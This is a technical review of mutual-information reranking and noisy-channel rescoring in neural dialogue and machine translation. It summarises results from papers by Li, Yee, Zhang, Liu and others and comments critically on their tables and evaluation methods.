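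The paper also reports BLEU scores for reranking at different beam widths: 5.90 for a beam of 200, 5.86 for 50 and 5.76 for 20. It doesn't explain why the 5.90 differs from the 5.22 in its main results, but the scores may come from different data.

For film dialogue, they trained on subtitles and tested on 2,000 exchanges from film scripts, because subtitle files don't show who is speaking.

| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
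|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Subtracting the prior | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
| Reranking with a reverse model | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

Subtraction raised BLEU by 36 per cent. The paper prints "+28.2%" for reranking, but an increase from 1.28 to 1.44 is 12.5 per cent.

The sample replies show the change in style. To "How come you never say it?", the direct model replied "I don't know", and the model with subtraction replied "Because I don't want to hurt you". But some of the new replies were different without being better. To "I'm losing my grip.", the direct model replied "I don't know what you are talking about", and the model with subtraction replied "I'm the only one in the world."

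### What the judges preferred

Li and colleagues also had people compare the reranked replies with those of the other systems on 1,000 Twitter messages. Five judges saw each pair and could call it a tie. The gain is the average difference between the two replies' scores.

| Reranking compared with | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model, beam of 200 | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
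| Direct model, greedy choice | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Statistical system | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Statistical system with neural reranking | 0.28 | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The paper doesn't say exactly how it converted preferences into scores. If the preferred reply got 1 and the other 0, a gain of 0.11 could mean that judges chose the reranked reply 50 per cent of the time, the direct model's reply 39 per cent of the time, and neither in the remaining 11 per cent. That advantage is modest, and the instruction to prefer the more specific reply probably enlarged it. Other judges, who weren't given that instruction, rated the overall quality of the reranked replies at an average of 3.84 out of 5. They didn't rate any other system, so this score can't show whether reranking improved quality.

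The statistical system lost by the widest margin, even though its replies used more varied words. It treated replying as a kind of translation, and learned which words and phrases in a reply tend to go with which ones in a message. But a reply doesn't restate its message the way a translation restates its source, so these pairings can produce varied words without a sensible answer. That is probably why the judges disliked its replies.

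BLEU was also a poor guide here. The statistical system with neural reranking scored higher on BLEU than the direct model with a beam of 200 (4.44 against 4.31), but lost to the reranked chatbot by a much wider margin than the direct model did.

### When every candidate is dull

On film dialogue, reranking improved BLEU only about a third as much as subtraction did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the candidate lists. Four stock phrases made up about a third of the direct model's replies, and the candidate lists were just as generic. If the choice is between "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir.", there is no better reply for the reverse model to promote. Subtraction can lower the score of a stock opening before the search has committed to it.

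Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), gives different figures for film dialogue, with reranking ahead. BLEU was 7.16 for the direct model, 7.60 with subtraction and 8.26 with reranking. The dissertation doesn't say what had changed, but the direct model's replies were much more varied, with a distinct-2 of 0.133 instead of 0.0136. That fits the explanation, since a model with less dull replies should also produce better lists to rerank.

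Beam search can return nearly identical candidates even when the beam is wide. Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*, found that the candidates from a beam of 200 often differed only in punctuation or small changes in word form. To get more varied candidates, they penalised each partial output according to its rank among the continuations of the same prefix.

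Suppose a beam of two holds "he" and "it", and the best extensions score −1.0 for "he is", −1.3 for "he has", −1.5 for "it is" and −1.9 for "it has". Ordinary beam search keeps "he is" and "he has", so every later candidate starts with "he". If the search instead ranks the extensions of each word separately and subtracts 1 point per rank, "he is" and "it is" lose 1 point, and "he has" and "it has" lose 2. The search then keeps "he is" at −2.0 and "it is" at −2.5, so later candidates can start with either word.

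Li and Jurafsky tested this in translation, where they reranked candidates by

log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y) + γ log p(y) + ηT.

Here the prior has a positive weight because a good translation should read like ordinary text. The positive weight brings the formula close to the noisy-channel score in the next section. The table shows BLEU scores for English-to-German translation as each term is added in turn. The stronger system uses attention, which lets the network look back at individual source words, and it also fills in words missing from its vocabulary.

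| Score used | Basic system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model only | 13.2 | 20.5 |
| + length | 13.6 | 20.9 |
| + reverse model | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| + prior | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| + more varied list | 15.8 | 22.6 |

The reverse model gave the largest single gain, 1.4 BLEU points for the basic system and 0.9 for the stronger one. The more varied list added another 0.4 and 0.5. From English to French, the full set of changes raised BLEU from 29.0 to 32.2 for the basic system and from 33.4 to 36.3 for the stronger one. Genericness is a smaller problem in translation than in conversation, so these gains probably have another cause. The reverse model can penalise a translation that omits part of the source text, because the missing part is then hard to predict from the translation.

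### Using the reverse score earlier

Reranking happens after the search has discarded most possible replies. *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017) notes that this can be too late, and cites evidence that reranking helps with short outputs but not with longer ones. It instead proposes training a second network to predict, from a partial reply, the reverse model's score for the complete reply. Beam search can then use this prediction at every step.

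Han, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Dialogue Generation*, compared this lookahead with several other methods on film dialogue. Their own method uses a network that produces all the words of a reply at once, each one independent of the others given the message. This lets them estimate the reverse score separately for each word:

score(y) = Σ_t [(1 − λ) log p(y_t|x) + (λ/T) log p(x|y_t)].

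The method uses this score to generate candidate replies, and ordinary direct and reverse models then choose the final one. Judges rated replies to 1,000 messages. The last two columns show how many replies the judges considered coherent and how many they thought added something new to the conversation.

| System | BLEU | Distinct-2 | Coherent | Adds content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model, beam of 10 | 1.64 | 9.5% | 41.9% | 31.4% |
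| Reranking | 2.10 | 20.5% | 46.8% | 43.2% |
| Reranking, more varied list | 2.16 | 27.3% | 47.4% | 54.8% |
| Lookahead | 2.34 | 25.2% | 49.4% | 48.7% |
| Word-by-word reverse score | 2.68 | 27.0% | 52.9% | 55.3% |
| Human replies | – | 58.1% | 61.8% | 69.4% |

The word-by-word method probably did best because of how it used the reverse score. Without mutual information, the same kind of network scored 1.54 on BLEU, slightly below the ordinary direct model. Han and colleagues also noticed that most of the ordinary reranked replies began with "I". The candidates shared their openings, so reranking could only choose between endings.

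A reply with more content isn't always better. When asked what had caused an explosion, the reranked system answered "i have no idea." and the word-by-word system gave motor failure as the cause. Neither system had any information about an explosion, so the dull answer was more accurate.

### A fixed list of candidates

Researchers can test the score separately from the list by giving every method the same candidates. Bukhari, Khalid and Aamir (2026) did this in *System X* with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, which they had trained further on customer-service conversations. For each of 500 points in real dialogues, the model ranked 100 possible replies, including the human agent's actual reply.

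Ranking replies by average log-probability per token favoured all-purpose lines such as "is there anything else I can help you with?" and put the true reply first only 2.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for random guessing. Bukhari and colleagues then subtracted the log-probability of the same reply after an empty conversation, which gives the mutual-information score with λ = 1. With this score, the true reply came first 15.0 per cent of the time and in the top ten 49.4 per cent of the time, up from 22.0 per cent.

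A small model from 2026 therefore still favours generic replies, and the 2015 correction still helps. The test doesn't show that the correction makes a chatbot better, because a chatbot has to write its own candidates, which may not include a good reply. Specialised retrieval models had also reached about 22 per cent on the same task, though under a different test procedure.

### DialoGPT: sampled candidates and a reverse model

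Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used sampling to get a more varied list of candidate replies from DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot made by training the language model GPT-2 further on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. The 345-million-parameter version wrote 16 replies to each message by sampling from the ten most probable tokens at each step. A reverse model of the same size then picked the reply that made the message most probable.

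The direct model's probability has no weight in this final choice, so λ is 1 within the list. An odd reply like "Blue!" is less of a risk than in an open search, because a reply that has a very low probability under the direct model seldom gets into a list of 16.

The table shows results on 6,000 Reddit messages. NIST is a variant of BLEU that gives more credit for matching rarer word sequences.

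| System | NIST | BLEU | Distinct-2 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 3.06 | 4.56 | 26.3% | 12.2 |
| Beam search | 3.50 | 7.92 | 48.7% | 11.3 |
| Reranking with a reverse model | 3.33 | 3.94 | 45.6% | 17.2 |
| Human replies | 4.25 | 7.48 | 63.0% | 13.1 |

Beam search had the best automatic scores of the three systems, but judges liked it least. They preferred greedy decoding to beam search by 50 per cent to 40 on relevance. They preferred reranking to greedy decoding by 52 per cent to 40 on relevance and by 54 to 41 on informativeness.

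The reranked replies scored slightly higher than human ones on relevance, 48 per cent to 43. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the human replies were erratic or relied on internet jokes that the judges didn't know.

These comparisons can't show how much of the gain came from the reverse model, because the reranked system both sampled its replies and chose among them, while the baseline used greedy choice. The study didn't include a fairer baseline that returned one of the 16 samples at random. The reranked replies were also about 40 per cent longer than the greedy ones, which may have made them seem more informative.

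### Replies that repeat the message

Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, training the chatbot to write replies that the reverse model scored highly. The chatbot learned to repeat the user's message. A message is easiest to predict from a copy of itself, so a copy gets a very high reverse score without answering anything. Reranking limits this fault because it can return a copy only if the direct model generates one.

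Bao, He and colleagues (2020) argue in *PLATO-2* that a weaker form of the fault remains, because the reverse score favours replies that share words with the conversation so far, which makes long conversations repetitive. They had chatbots talk to themselves and asked people to rate the conversations from 0 to 2. DialoGPT scored 0.34 for engagingness, and a PLATO-2 model of similar size scored 1.30.

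The comparison is weak evidence against the reverse score itself because the two chatbots also differed in training data, design and reply length, which averaged 9 words for DialoGPT and 23 for PLATO-2. DialoGPT's distinct-2 was also higher (0.508 against 0.435). However, the rest of the evidence for DialoGPT concerns single replies, and a habit of echoing the user would do more damage over ten turns than over one.

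PLATO-2 writes 20 candidates and chooses between them with a classifier. Bao and colleagues trained the classifier to tell the real reply to a message from a reply taken at random from the data. They present this as an alternative to mutual information, but the two are closely related. If real and random replies are equally common in training, the best possible classifier gives a reply odds of

p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))

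of being the real one. The logarithm of these odds is the pointwise mutual information. For a given message, a perfect classifier and a perfect reverse model would therefore rank the candidates in the same order. Any advantage of the classifier must come from how well a real network learns the task.

### Specific but implausible replies

Ko and colleagues pushed chatbots towards specific replies more directly. They sorted the training replies into five levels of specificity, gave the network the level with each example, and then requested the highest level when using it. As the previous section described, about a third of the replies they inspected were implausible. About 45 per cent of these contained a word that didn't fit, as when one chatbot said it worked for a non-profit that "sells the holocaust". Another 30 per cent or so had parts that clashed, such as a reply that expressed worry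 about affording a babysitter and then said "i am a millionaire". About 15 per cent used the wrong connecting word between their parts.

Their answer was another round of reranking, with a score for plausibility instead of mutual information. They took real replies and damaged each one in one of four ways:

- replacing a phrase with a phrase from another reply
- replacing a noun, verb, adjective or adverb with a random word of the same kind
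- replacing a connecting word, such as "but", with another
- replacing a pronoun, preposition or other function word with another.

Ko and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect each of the four kinds of damage. The chatbot then generated 15 candidates for each message, and the system chose the one with the lowest average probability of damage across the four classifiers. To get varied candidates, the researchers switched off random parts of the network each time it generated a reply. They found that this varied the meaning of the replies more than the penalty on shared beginnings, which mostly produced sentences with similar structure and phrases.

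Five judges rated replies to 250 messages from PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between strangers. The first two ratings run from 1 to 5.

| System | Informative | On topic | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 3.01 | 2.84 | 86.9% |
| Forced to be specific | 3.31 | 2.92 | 65.2% |
| Forced to be specific, then reranked | 3.39 | 3.45 | 71.7% |
| Subtracting the prior | 2.79 | 3.23 | 79.0% |

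Reranking recovered less than a third of the lost plausibility, but it also made the replies more relevant. The last row shows an independent test of the subtraction method from 2015. The method's replies were more relevant than the direct model's, but less informative and less plausible. On film subtitles, its replies were instead more informative (3.29 against 3.10), slightly less relevant (3.07 against 3.18) and more plausible (90.4 per cent against 82.4). Judges also found 90.0 per cent of them grammatical, against 82.4 per cent for the direct model, so limiting the penalty to the first few tokens seems to have worked.

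Judges may penalise generic replies, but they can also favour them because a vague reply is easy to accept as relevant. When Ko and colleagues removed any one of their three measures of specificity, the replies became less informative, but their ratings for staying on topic rose from 2.92 to between 3.10 and 3.35. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023), a survey of chatbot failures, describes the same pattern in other studies, where people often rated generic replies as highly appropriate and richer replies as less plausible.

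## Noisy-channel rescoring

Li and Jurafsky's translation score combined the direct model, the reverse model and the prior. Other researchers arrived at the same three parts from an older idea, the noisy channel that Claude Shannon described in 1948. A receiver gets a distorted signal x and wants to recover the original y. By Bayes' rule, the best guess is the y that maximises p(x|y) × p(y), where p(x|y) describes how the channel distorts originals and p(y) is how common each original is. Speech recognisers and spelling correctors have used this method, as did the statistical translation systems of the 1990s, which treated a French sentence as garbled English.

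Yu, Blunsom and colleagues rebuilt the method with neural networks in *The Neural Noisy Channel* (2016). One attraction was that the prior can learn from any text in the output language, while the direct model needs matched pairs of inputs and outputs. The other was protection against explaining away, in which a model neglects the input after a predictable opening.

### How a predictable opening hides the message

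*Pretraining the Noisy Channel Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure in a booking assistant. One hotel fits the user's request, but after beginning the reply with "There is", the direct model tends to continue with "no". Those opening words make "no" likely by themselves, and the available hotel has too little influence on the prediction.

Suppose that after "There is" the direct model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "one" a probability of 0.3, so it prefers the wrong word by two to one. A reverse model works from the reply back to the input. Its score has one factor for each of the input's S tokens:

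p(x|y) = p(x₁|y) × p(x₂|x₁, y) × … × p(x_S|x₁, …, x_{S−1}, y).

Suppose the input includes the search result "hotels found: 1". The token "1" might have a probability of 0.9 if the reply reports one hotel and 0.02 if it reports none. If the other tokens are about equally probable either way, the reverse model gives the input 45 times the probability under the correct reply. Adding log p(x|y) to the direct score with a weight above about 0.18 then reverses the direct model's choice.

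The direct model's score includes probabilities only for the reply's tokens, so the model can ignore an input token and still give the reply a high probability. The reverse model's score includes a probability for every input token, so a reply that omits or contradicts part of the input makes those tokens less probable. The reverse model can also suffer from explaining away, because it can predict an input word from the words before it without using the reply. But such a word gets about the same probability under every reply, so it barely affects the ranking.

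This protection works in only one direction, because p(x|y) does not require each word of the reply to have a basis in the input. A reply with one correct fact and two invented ones can still score well.

The noisy-channel papers trace the problem to *Conditional Structure versus Conditional Estimation in NLP Models* (Klein and Manning, 2002), which studied programs that label each word of a sentence as a part of speech, such as a noun or verb. One of these programs predicted each label from the previous label and the current word. In theory, if the previous label almost determines the next one, the word has no influence. This is the label bias discussed earlier in connection with short translations.

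Klein and Manning found the opposite in their data. In "All the indexes dove.", the program gave "All" its most common label, which was wrong. "The" always gets the same label, so the program did not penalise an unlikely label before it. Hiding such one-label words from the program raised its accuracy from 89.2 to 90.4 per cent. A program in noisy-channel form, which multiplied a prior over label sequences by the probability of the words given the labels, reached 91.2 per cent. The paper is therefore good evidence that explaining away happens and that the noisy-channel form helps, but in its main example the input outweighed the context.

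### The combined score

Shannon's rule needs only the reverse model and the prior. Neural systems usually keep the direct model as well, because they need it to propose candidates, and they weight the parts:

score(y) = log p(y|x) + λ₁ log p(x|y) + λ₂ log p(y).

Many systems add a reward for length. Bayes' rule shows what the weights do. Since log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(y), the score becomes

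(1 + λ₁) log p(y|x) + (λ₂ − λ₁) log p(y) + λ₁ log p(x).

As in the derivation of MMI, the last term can be ignored. If the three models satisfied Bayes' rule exactly, equal values of λ₁ and λ₂ would cancel the prior and leave the direct model's ranking unchanged. Setting λ₂ to zero would give the MMI score of the previous section, with a weight of λ₁/(1 + λ₁) on the prior. A λ₂ larger than λ₁ would favour replies that are common whatever the message, which is the reverse of what MMI does.

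Any gain at equal weights must therefore come from somewhere else. Separately trained models make different mistakes, and the prior may have learned from text that the direct model never saw. The hotel example shows how different mistakes can help. A direct model that has stopped using the input behaves much like a prior, so suppose that the prior, like the direct model, prefers "no" by two to one. The reverse model and the prior together then favour "one" by 22.5 to one. They could not disagree with the direct model like this if all three were consistent with Bayes' rule, and the combination helps because the direct model is wrong.

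The reverse model and the prior often get equal weights in practice. In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019) first tuned the two weights separately, then found that one shared weight was just as accurate and easier to tune.

### Reranking and online search

The simplest way to use the score is reranking, in which the reverse model and the prior each score every finished candidate once. A list of 100 candidates requires 100 passes through each model.

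Online search uses the combined score while the output is still growing, so it can keep partial outputs that the direct model would have dropped. The difficulty is that p(x|y) depends on the whole of y. Scoring every possible next token would take a separate pass through the reverse model for each word in the vocabulary, whereas the direct model gets all those probabilities from a single pass. Yu and colleagues and Yee and colleagues both use the direct model as a filter. In the version by Yee and colleagues, each step of the search works as follows:

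1. For each of the k₁ partial outputs in the beam, the direct model proposes its k₂ most probable next tokens.
2. The reverse model and the prior score all k₁ × k₂ extended outputs.
3. The search keeps the best k₁ by the combined score and repeats.

With their usual settings of k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 10, the reverse model scores 50 partial outputs per step. For a 20-token translation, it must score 1,000 partial outputs, ten times as many as when reranking 100 candidates.

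The reverse model also has to score unfinished outputs. Yu and colleagues designed one that does this by either reading another token of the output or predicting the next word of the source at each step. This is efficient but works best when the two languages have similar word order.

Yee and colleagues instead used an ordinary translation network trained on complete sentence pairs, and had it predict the whole source from the part of the translation generated so far. A network trained on partial translations was slightly better at predicting the source from short fragments, but its advantage disappeared after 15 tokens, and on full sentences it was 5.7 BLEU points worse.

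The scores are also unbalanced for partial outputs. After two tokens, the direct score has only two terms, while the reverse score covers the entire source and outweighs it. Yee and colleagues therefore divided the direct score by the number of output tokens so far, and the reverse and language-model scores by the length of the source. On German-to-English news, online search with this scaling scored 41.0 BLEU, against 39.0 for direct beam search. Without the scaling it scored 40.0, no better than averaging two direct models.

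### What each part contributes to translation

Yu and colleagues first tested their system on writing headlines from the opening sentence of a news story. With 1 million training pairs, the direct model scored 31.3 on ROUGE-1, a word-overlap measure for summaries, and the full combination scored 33.2. With 3.8 million pairs the scores were 33.8 and 34.4, so the gain shrank by more than two thirds. Human raters preferred the noisy-channel headline for 212 news items and the direct model's for 135. They rated both headlines bad for 188 items and both good for 106.

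For Chinese-to-English translation, the direct model scored 23.3 BLEU. Adding the prior alone did not change the score, but the reverse model and prior together scored 26.3, and all three scored 26.4. These gains overstate the benefit, because an ordinary translation network with attention scored 25.3 on the same data.

The reverse model can help fix omissions in translations. In one example, the direct model produced "the two sides may hold consultations on next week", leaving out what the consultations were about. The noisy-channel version included "on this issue".

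In a third task, producing the inflected forms of German nouns, the prior accounted for most of the improvement over the direct model. Accuracy was 87.7 per cent for the direct model alone, 90.3 with the prior added and 90.9 with all the components. Without the direct model, it fell to 78.1.

Yee and colleagues separated the effects of the components more carefully. The table gives BLEU scores on German-to-English news after reranking candidate lists of two sizes. The right-to-left model is another direct model that produces the translation from last word to first.

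| Score used | 5 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| Two direct models averaged | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| Direct + reverse | 39.7 | 40.5 |
| Direct + prior | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| Direct + right-to-left + prior | 40.4 | 41.8 |
| Direct + reverse + prior | 40.8 | 43.2 |

With 100 candidates, the full score gained 4.0 points over direct decoding, more than the combined gains of the reverse model alone (1.3) and the prior alone (1.5). A prior trained on 193 million English sentences measures fluency well, but it has no access to the source, so without the reverse model it can promote a fluent sentence with a different meaning.

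The row without the prior is the MMI reranking score from the previous section, and it accounts for only a third of the gain. The right-to-left row shows how much adding any second model helps. Combined with the prior, the right-to-left model gained 2.6 points, so the remaining 1.4 points came specifically from predicting the source.

Results with the full score also kept improving as the candidate list grew, while those from direct decoding stayed flat. Reranking 100 finished candidates beat online search with a beam of 5 by about 2 points, although online search can in principle reach more outputs. Yee and colleagues attribute this gap to the reverse model's need for context. When they reranked using only the beginning of each candidate, the reverse model benefited much more from each additional stretch of text than the alternatives did.

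With 50 candidates, the test-set gains from reranking varied by language: 3.2 points from German to English, 2.1 from English to German and 2.2 on a separate, smaller German-to-English task. From Chinese to English, reranking gained only 1.2 points (24.4 to 25.6), and the averaged pair of direct models had already reached 25.2. Yee and colleagues do not explain the smaller gain.

### Making it faster

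*Language Models not just for Pre-training* (Bhosale, Yee et al., 2020) shows why plain online search is slow. At each step the direct model computes k₁ × V probabilities, where V is the vocabulary size. The reverse model computes k₁ × k₂ × S × V, because it predicts each of the S source tokens for each extended output. With k₂ = 10 and a source of 20 tokens, the reverse model computes 200 times as many probabilities as the direct model.

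They shrank the reverse model, reduced k₂ from 10 to 3, and computed probabilities only for the words in the source plus the 500 most frequent words. The table gives average BLEU over four German-to-English test sets and the time to translate one test set.

| System | BLEU | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 38.8 | 20 |
| Three direct models averaged | 39.5 | 59 |
| Direct + prior | 39.7 | 44 |
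| Full score, original method | 40.5 | 550 |
| Full score, reverse model of 24 million parameters | 40.5 | 92 |
| Full score, reverse model of 2.7 million parameters | 40.2 | 56 |

The smallest reverse model translated poorly, scoring 10.0 BLEU on its own against 38.0 for the largest, which had 283 million parameters. But it was almost as good as the largest at scoring candidate translations. Bhosale and colleagues conclude that the reverse model mainly has to tie the prior's preferences to the input, and even a weak model can recognise an unrelated sentence. Finer distinctions may need a stronger model, since the larger reverse models did better when the beam was wider.

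Another approach removes the extra models from use altogether. Pang, He and Cho (2021), in *Amortized Noisy Channel Neural Machine Translation*, trained a single network to imitate the reranker, so that greedy decoding from it would give similar translations. They left out the prior, so their target was again the MMI reranking score, log p(y|x) + γ log p(x|y). They tried three ways of training the network:

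- **Distillation:** rerank translations of the whole training set and train the new network on the winners.
- **Imitation learning:** adjust the network's probabilities at each step so that they score well under the direct and reverse models.
- **Q-learning:** train the network to predict, for each possible next token, the best total score that the finished translation could reach.

The Romanian-to-English results include the average log-probability of the translations under the direct and reverse models.

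| System | BLEU | Direct score | Reverse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model, greedy choice | 33.2 | −9.5 | −41.0 |
| Direct model, beam search | 34.0 | −9.0 | −40.2 |
| Reranking 70 candidates | 34.8 | −10.0 | −29.7 |
| Distillation | 34.0 | −17.2 | −35.4 |
| Imitation learning | 34.7 | −17.2 | −34.3 |
| Q-learning | 34.3 | −11.6 | −39.1 |
| Human translations | – | −55.3 | −59.0 |

Imitation learning came close to the reranker's BLEU at the speed of greedy decoding. On a German-to-English task, greedy decoding translated about 1,050 sentences per second, while the reranker translated 11. None of the three methods matched the reranker on the score it uses to rank translations. Q-learning had the most trouble with the reverse score, which is available only after the last token. On the longest source sentences, it produced garbled repetition, with almost a third of its tokens repeating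 one of the previous five.

Pang and colleagues tested whether distillation helped only because a network learns more easily from machine translations than from human ones. They also distilled ordinary beam search output. The resulting network scored 33.2 BLEU, against 34.0 for the one trained on reranked output, so the reverse model contributed something.

Human translations, in the last row of the table, had by far the lowest reverse score, although they are the standard that BLEU measures against. Human translators rephrase, which makes the exact source harder to recover. A high reverse score therefore indicates that nothing is missing, but raising it further probably favours literal translations. The chatbot in the previous section that learned to copy the user's message is an extreme case of the same tendency.

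### Translation contests

Reranking with the combined score became a regular part of Facebook's entries to WMT, an annual machine translation contest. *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* (2019) reports that the team ranked first in human evaluation in all four directions it entered, to and from English for both German and Russian. For English to German, raters gave the system a higher standardised score than the human translations (0.347 against 0.240). These rankings are for the whole system, which also used filtered data, synthetic training pairs and several models at once. *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020) describes using reranking to choose every translation the team submitted.

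The method helped most where translated text was scarce. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) describes a system for a separate contest that reranked all its translations, including those used as synthetic training data. In the final step, reranking raised BLEU from 32.5 with plain beam search to 35.2 for translation into English, but only from 38.9 to 39.4 for translation into Myanmar.

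By 2021 the gains from reranking in the large contests were slight. Tran, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission*, added the parts of their system one at a time. Reranking raised average BLEU by 0.5 points over seven directions into English and by 0.2 over seven out of English. Subramanian, Hrinchuk and colleagues (2021), in *NVIDIA NeMo's Neural Machine Translation Systems*, reranked 15 candidates with one shared weight for the reverse model and the prior. This raised BLEU by 0.8 points on average from English to German and by 0.3 from German to English, where the score fell on one of the four test sets.

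The algebra may explain this. If equal weighting gains nothing when the models agree, the benefit should shrink as the direct model learns what the others could have added. Contest systems already average several direct models, which cancels some of their individual errors. They also use back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by translating ordinary text from the output language into the input language. Tran and colleagues trained most of their priors on the same text that they had back-translated, so the direct models had already learned from it.

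### Text unlike the training data

Explaining away should be worst on unfamiliar input, where the network can use little of the source. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system on medical text and tested it on software manuals, the Koran, laws and film subtitles. Its BLEU fell from 61.5 on medical text to an average of 11.7 on the other four. The researchers judged 35 per cent of its translations in these new fields to be at least partly fluent but inadequate, compared with 4 per cent for an older statistical system.

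Some of the errors look like explaining away. One German source sentence compared Turkey's production with Chinese production, but the system translated the last phrase as "a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell", a common expression in medical text. After writing "Chinese", it apparently relied more on the familiar continuation than on the source. It also translated an instruction to be subtle as a statement about drug levels in patients with kidney disease.

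Müller and colleagues reranked 50 candidates per sentence. The table shows average BLEU before and after reranking for two base systems. The first translates in both directions, and the second was trained further with a reward for translations from which the source can be reconstructed.

| Base system and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way, German to English, medical | 61.4 | 62.7 |
| Two-way, German to English, other fields | 11.7 | 11.8 |
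| Reconstruction, German to English, other fields | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Two-way, German to Romansh, other field | 19.6 | 21.4 |
| Reconstruction, German to Romansh, other field | 21.2 | 21.6 |

From German to English, the gain was largest on the familiar medical text, the opposite of what explaining away would predict. Müller and colleagues offer two reasons. They tuned the weights on text from the training field, and tuning them on the new fields would have added another 0.5 to 1 point. The 50 candidates for each sentence may also have been too similar. If all of them are about kidney disease, for example, rescoring with the reverse model cannot select a better one.

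Training for reconstruction reduced the share of fluent but inadequate translations from 35 to 29 per cent. Müller and colleagues report no such count for reranking, so its effect on that share is unknown. They also caution that BLEU did not reflect a large difference between their statistical and neural systems. The two scored almost the same on the new fields (11.8 and 11.7), although the statistical system's translations were mostly accurate but clumsy and the neural system's were fluent but often unrelated to the source.

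### Replies in task-oriented dialogue

Liu and colleagues applied the noisy-channel score to assistants that help a user complete a task, such as booking a train. They argue that direct decoding prefers short, generic replies because of explaining away, and that a reverse model should penalise such replies. But short replies and generic replies have separate causes, and a model can give a generic reply even if it uses the message correctly.

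Their assistant reads the conversation, records what the user wants, such as a train to Cambridge on Tuesday, and searches a database. It then predicts what kind of reply to give, such as stating a departure time and offering to book, and writes the reply with placeholders for details such as times. It uses the direct model to record what the user wants, and the noisy-channel score to choose the kind of reply and its wording.

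The experiments used three datasets. MultiWOZ has 10,438 conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and four other subjects. CamRest676 has 676 conversations about restaurants. SMCalFlow has 41,517 conversations about calendars, weather, places and people.

Because these collections are small, Liu and colleagues trained each network in stages. They started with about 102 million Reddit comment threads, using the last comment as the reply, then moved to about 40,000 conversations from two other task-oriented collections, Taskmaster and Schema-Guided Dialogue, and finally to the target dataset. For online search, they trained the reverse model on replies cut off at random points. Yee and colleagues had found that similar training hurt performance on full sentences, but Liu and colleagues don't report a comparison.

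The table shows results on MultiWOZ after all stages of training. "Inform" is the share of conversations in which the assistant found the right hotel, train or other item. "Success" is the share in which it also supplied the details the user asked for, such as a phone number. The combined score is BLEU plus the average of Inform and Success.

| System | Parameters | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
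|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct decoding | 114 million | 85.2 | 72.9 | 17.0 | 96.1 |
| Reranking | 116 million | 85.6 | 73.8 | 19.4 | 99.1 |
| Online search | 116 million | 85.9 | 74.8 | 19.8 | 100.1 |
| Reranking | 292 million | 86.5 | 74.9 | 20.3 | 101.0 |
| Online search | 292 million | 86.9 | 76.2 | 20.6 | 102.1 |

Online search raised the success rate by 1.9 points with about the same number of parameters, and by 3.3 points in the larger version. Pretraining mattered far more, since the direct model's success rate was only 54.7 per cent without it. UBAR, an earlier direct model, had a higher success rate than any of the noisy-channel systems, at 79.5 per cent. The largest noisy-channel system beat it on the combined score only because its BLEU was higher.

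The other datasets gave similar results. On CamRest676, the large online system raised success from 84.3 to 85.3 per cent and BLEU from 24.9 to 26.9. On SMCalFlow, BLEU rose from 61.0 to 64.3. Online search took 11.0 seconds per turn on MultiWOZ, compared with 6.9 for reranking and 6.5 for direct decoding.

Liu and colleagues also measured some properties of the replies themselves. The figures below are for MultiWOZ, with the large system.

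| Replies | Average length | Zipf score | Repetition loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 16.9 | 1.22 | – |
| Direct decoding | 12.9 | 0.91 | 0.31% |
| Direct decoding + length reward | 17.7 | – | – |
| Reranking | 17.5 | 0.99 | 0.14% |
| Online search | 17.3 | 1.03 | 0.11% |

Replies from direct decoding were clearly too short, at 76 per cent of the human length, and the combined score corrected this. But a length reward alone did nearly as well, and the combined score also includes one, so these figures don't show that the reverse model made the replies longer.

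The Zipf scores don't support the claim about generic replies either. Direct decoding had the lowest score. If the score is the steepness of the rank-frequency curve, as is usual, this means direct decoding used common words less than people did, and the noisy-channel systems used them more than direct decoding did. Placeholders may distort the comparison, because they replace names and numbers in every reply. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings and no measure of how often a reply would fit other conversations.

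Their sample replies show a different fault in direct decoding, an answer that is incomplete but not generic in the way that "I don't know" is. Where the human agent gave a train's number and times and offered to book it, direct decoding gave only the journey time. The online system gave the train number and both times and offered a booking.

On the MultiWOZ development set, the full score reached 102.6 on the combined measure, compared with 96.7 for direct decoding. The prior, which favours common replies, was the most useful part. Removing it alone lowered the result by 2.7 points, compared with 1.7 for the reverse model, 1.7 for the direct model and 1.5 for the length reward.

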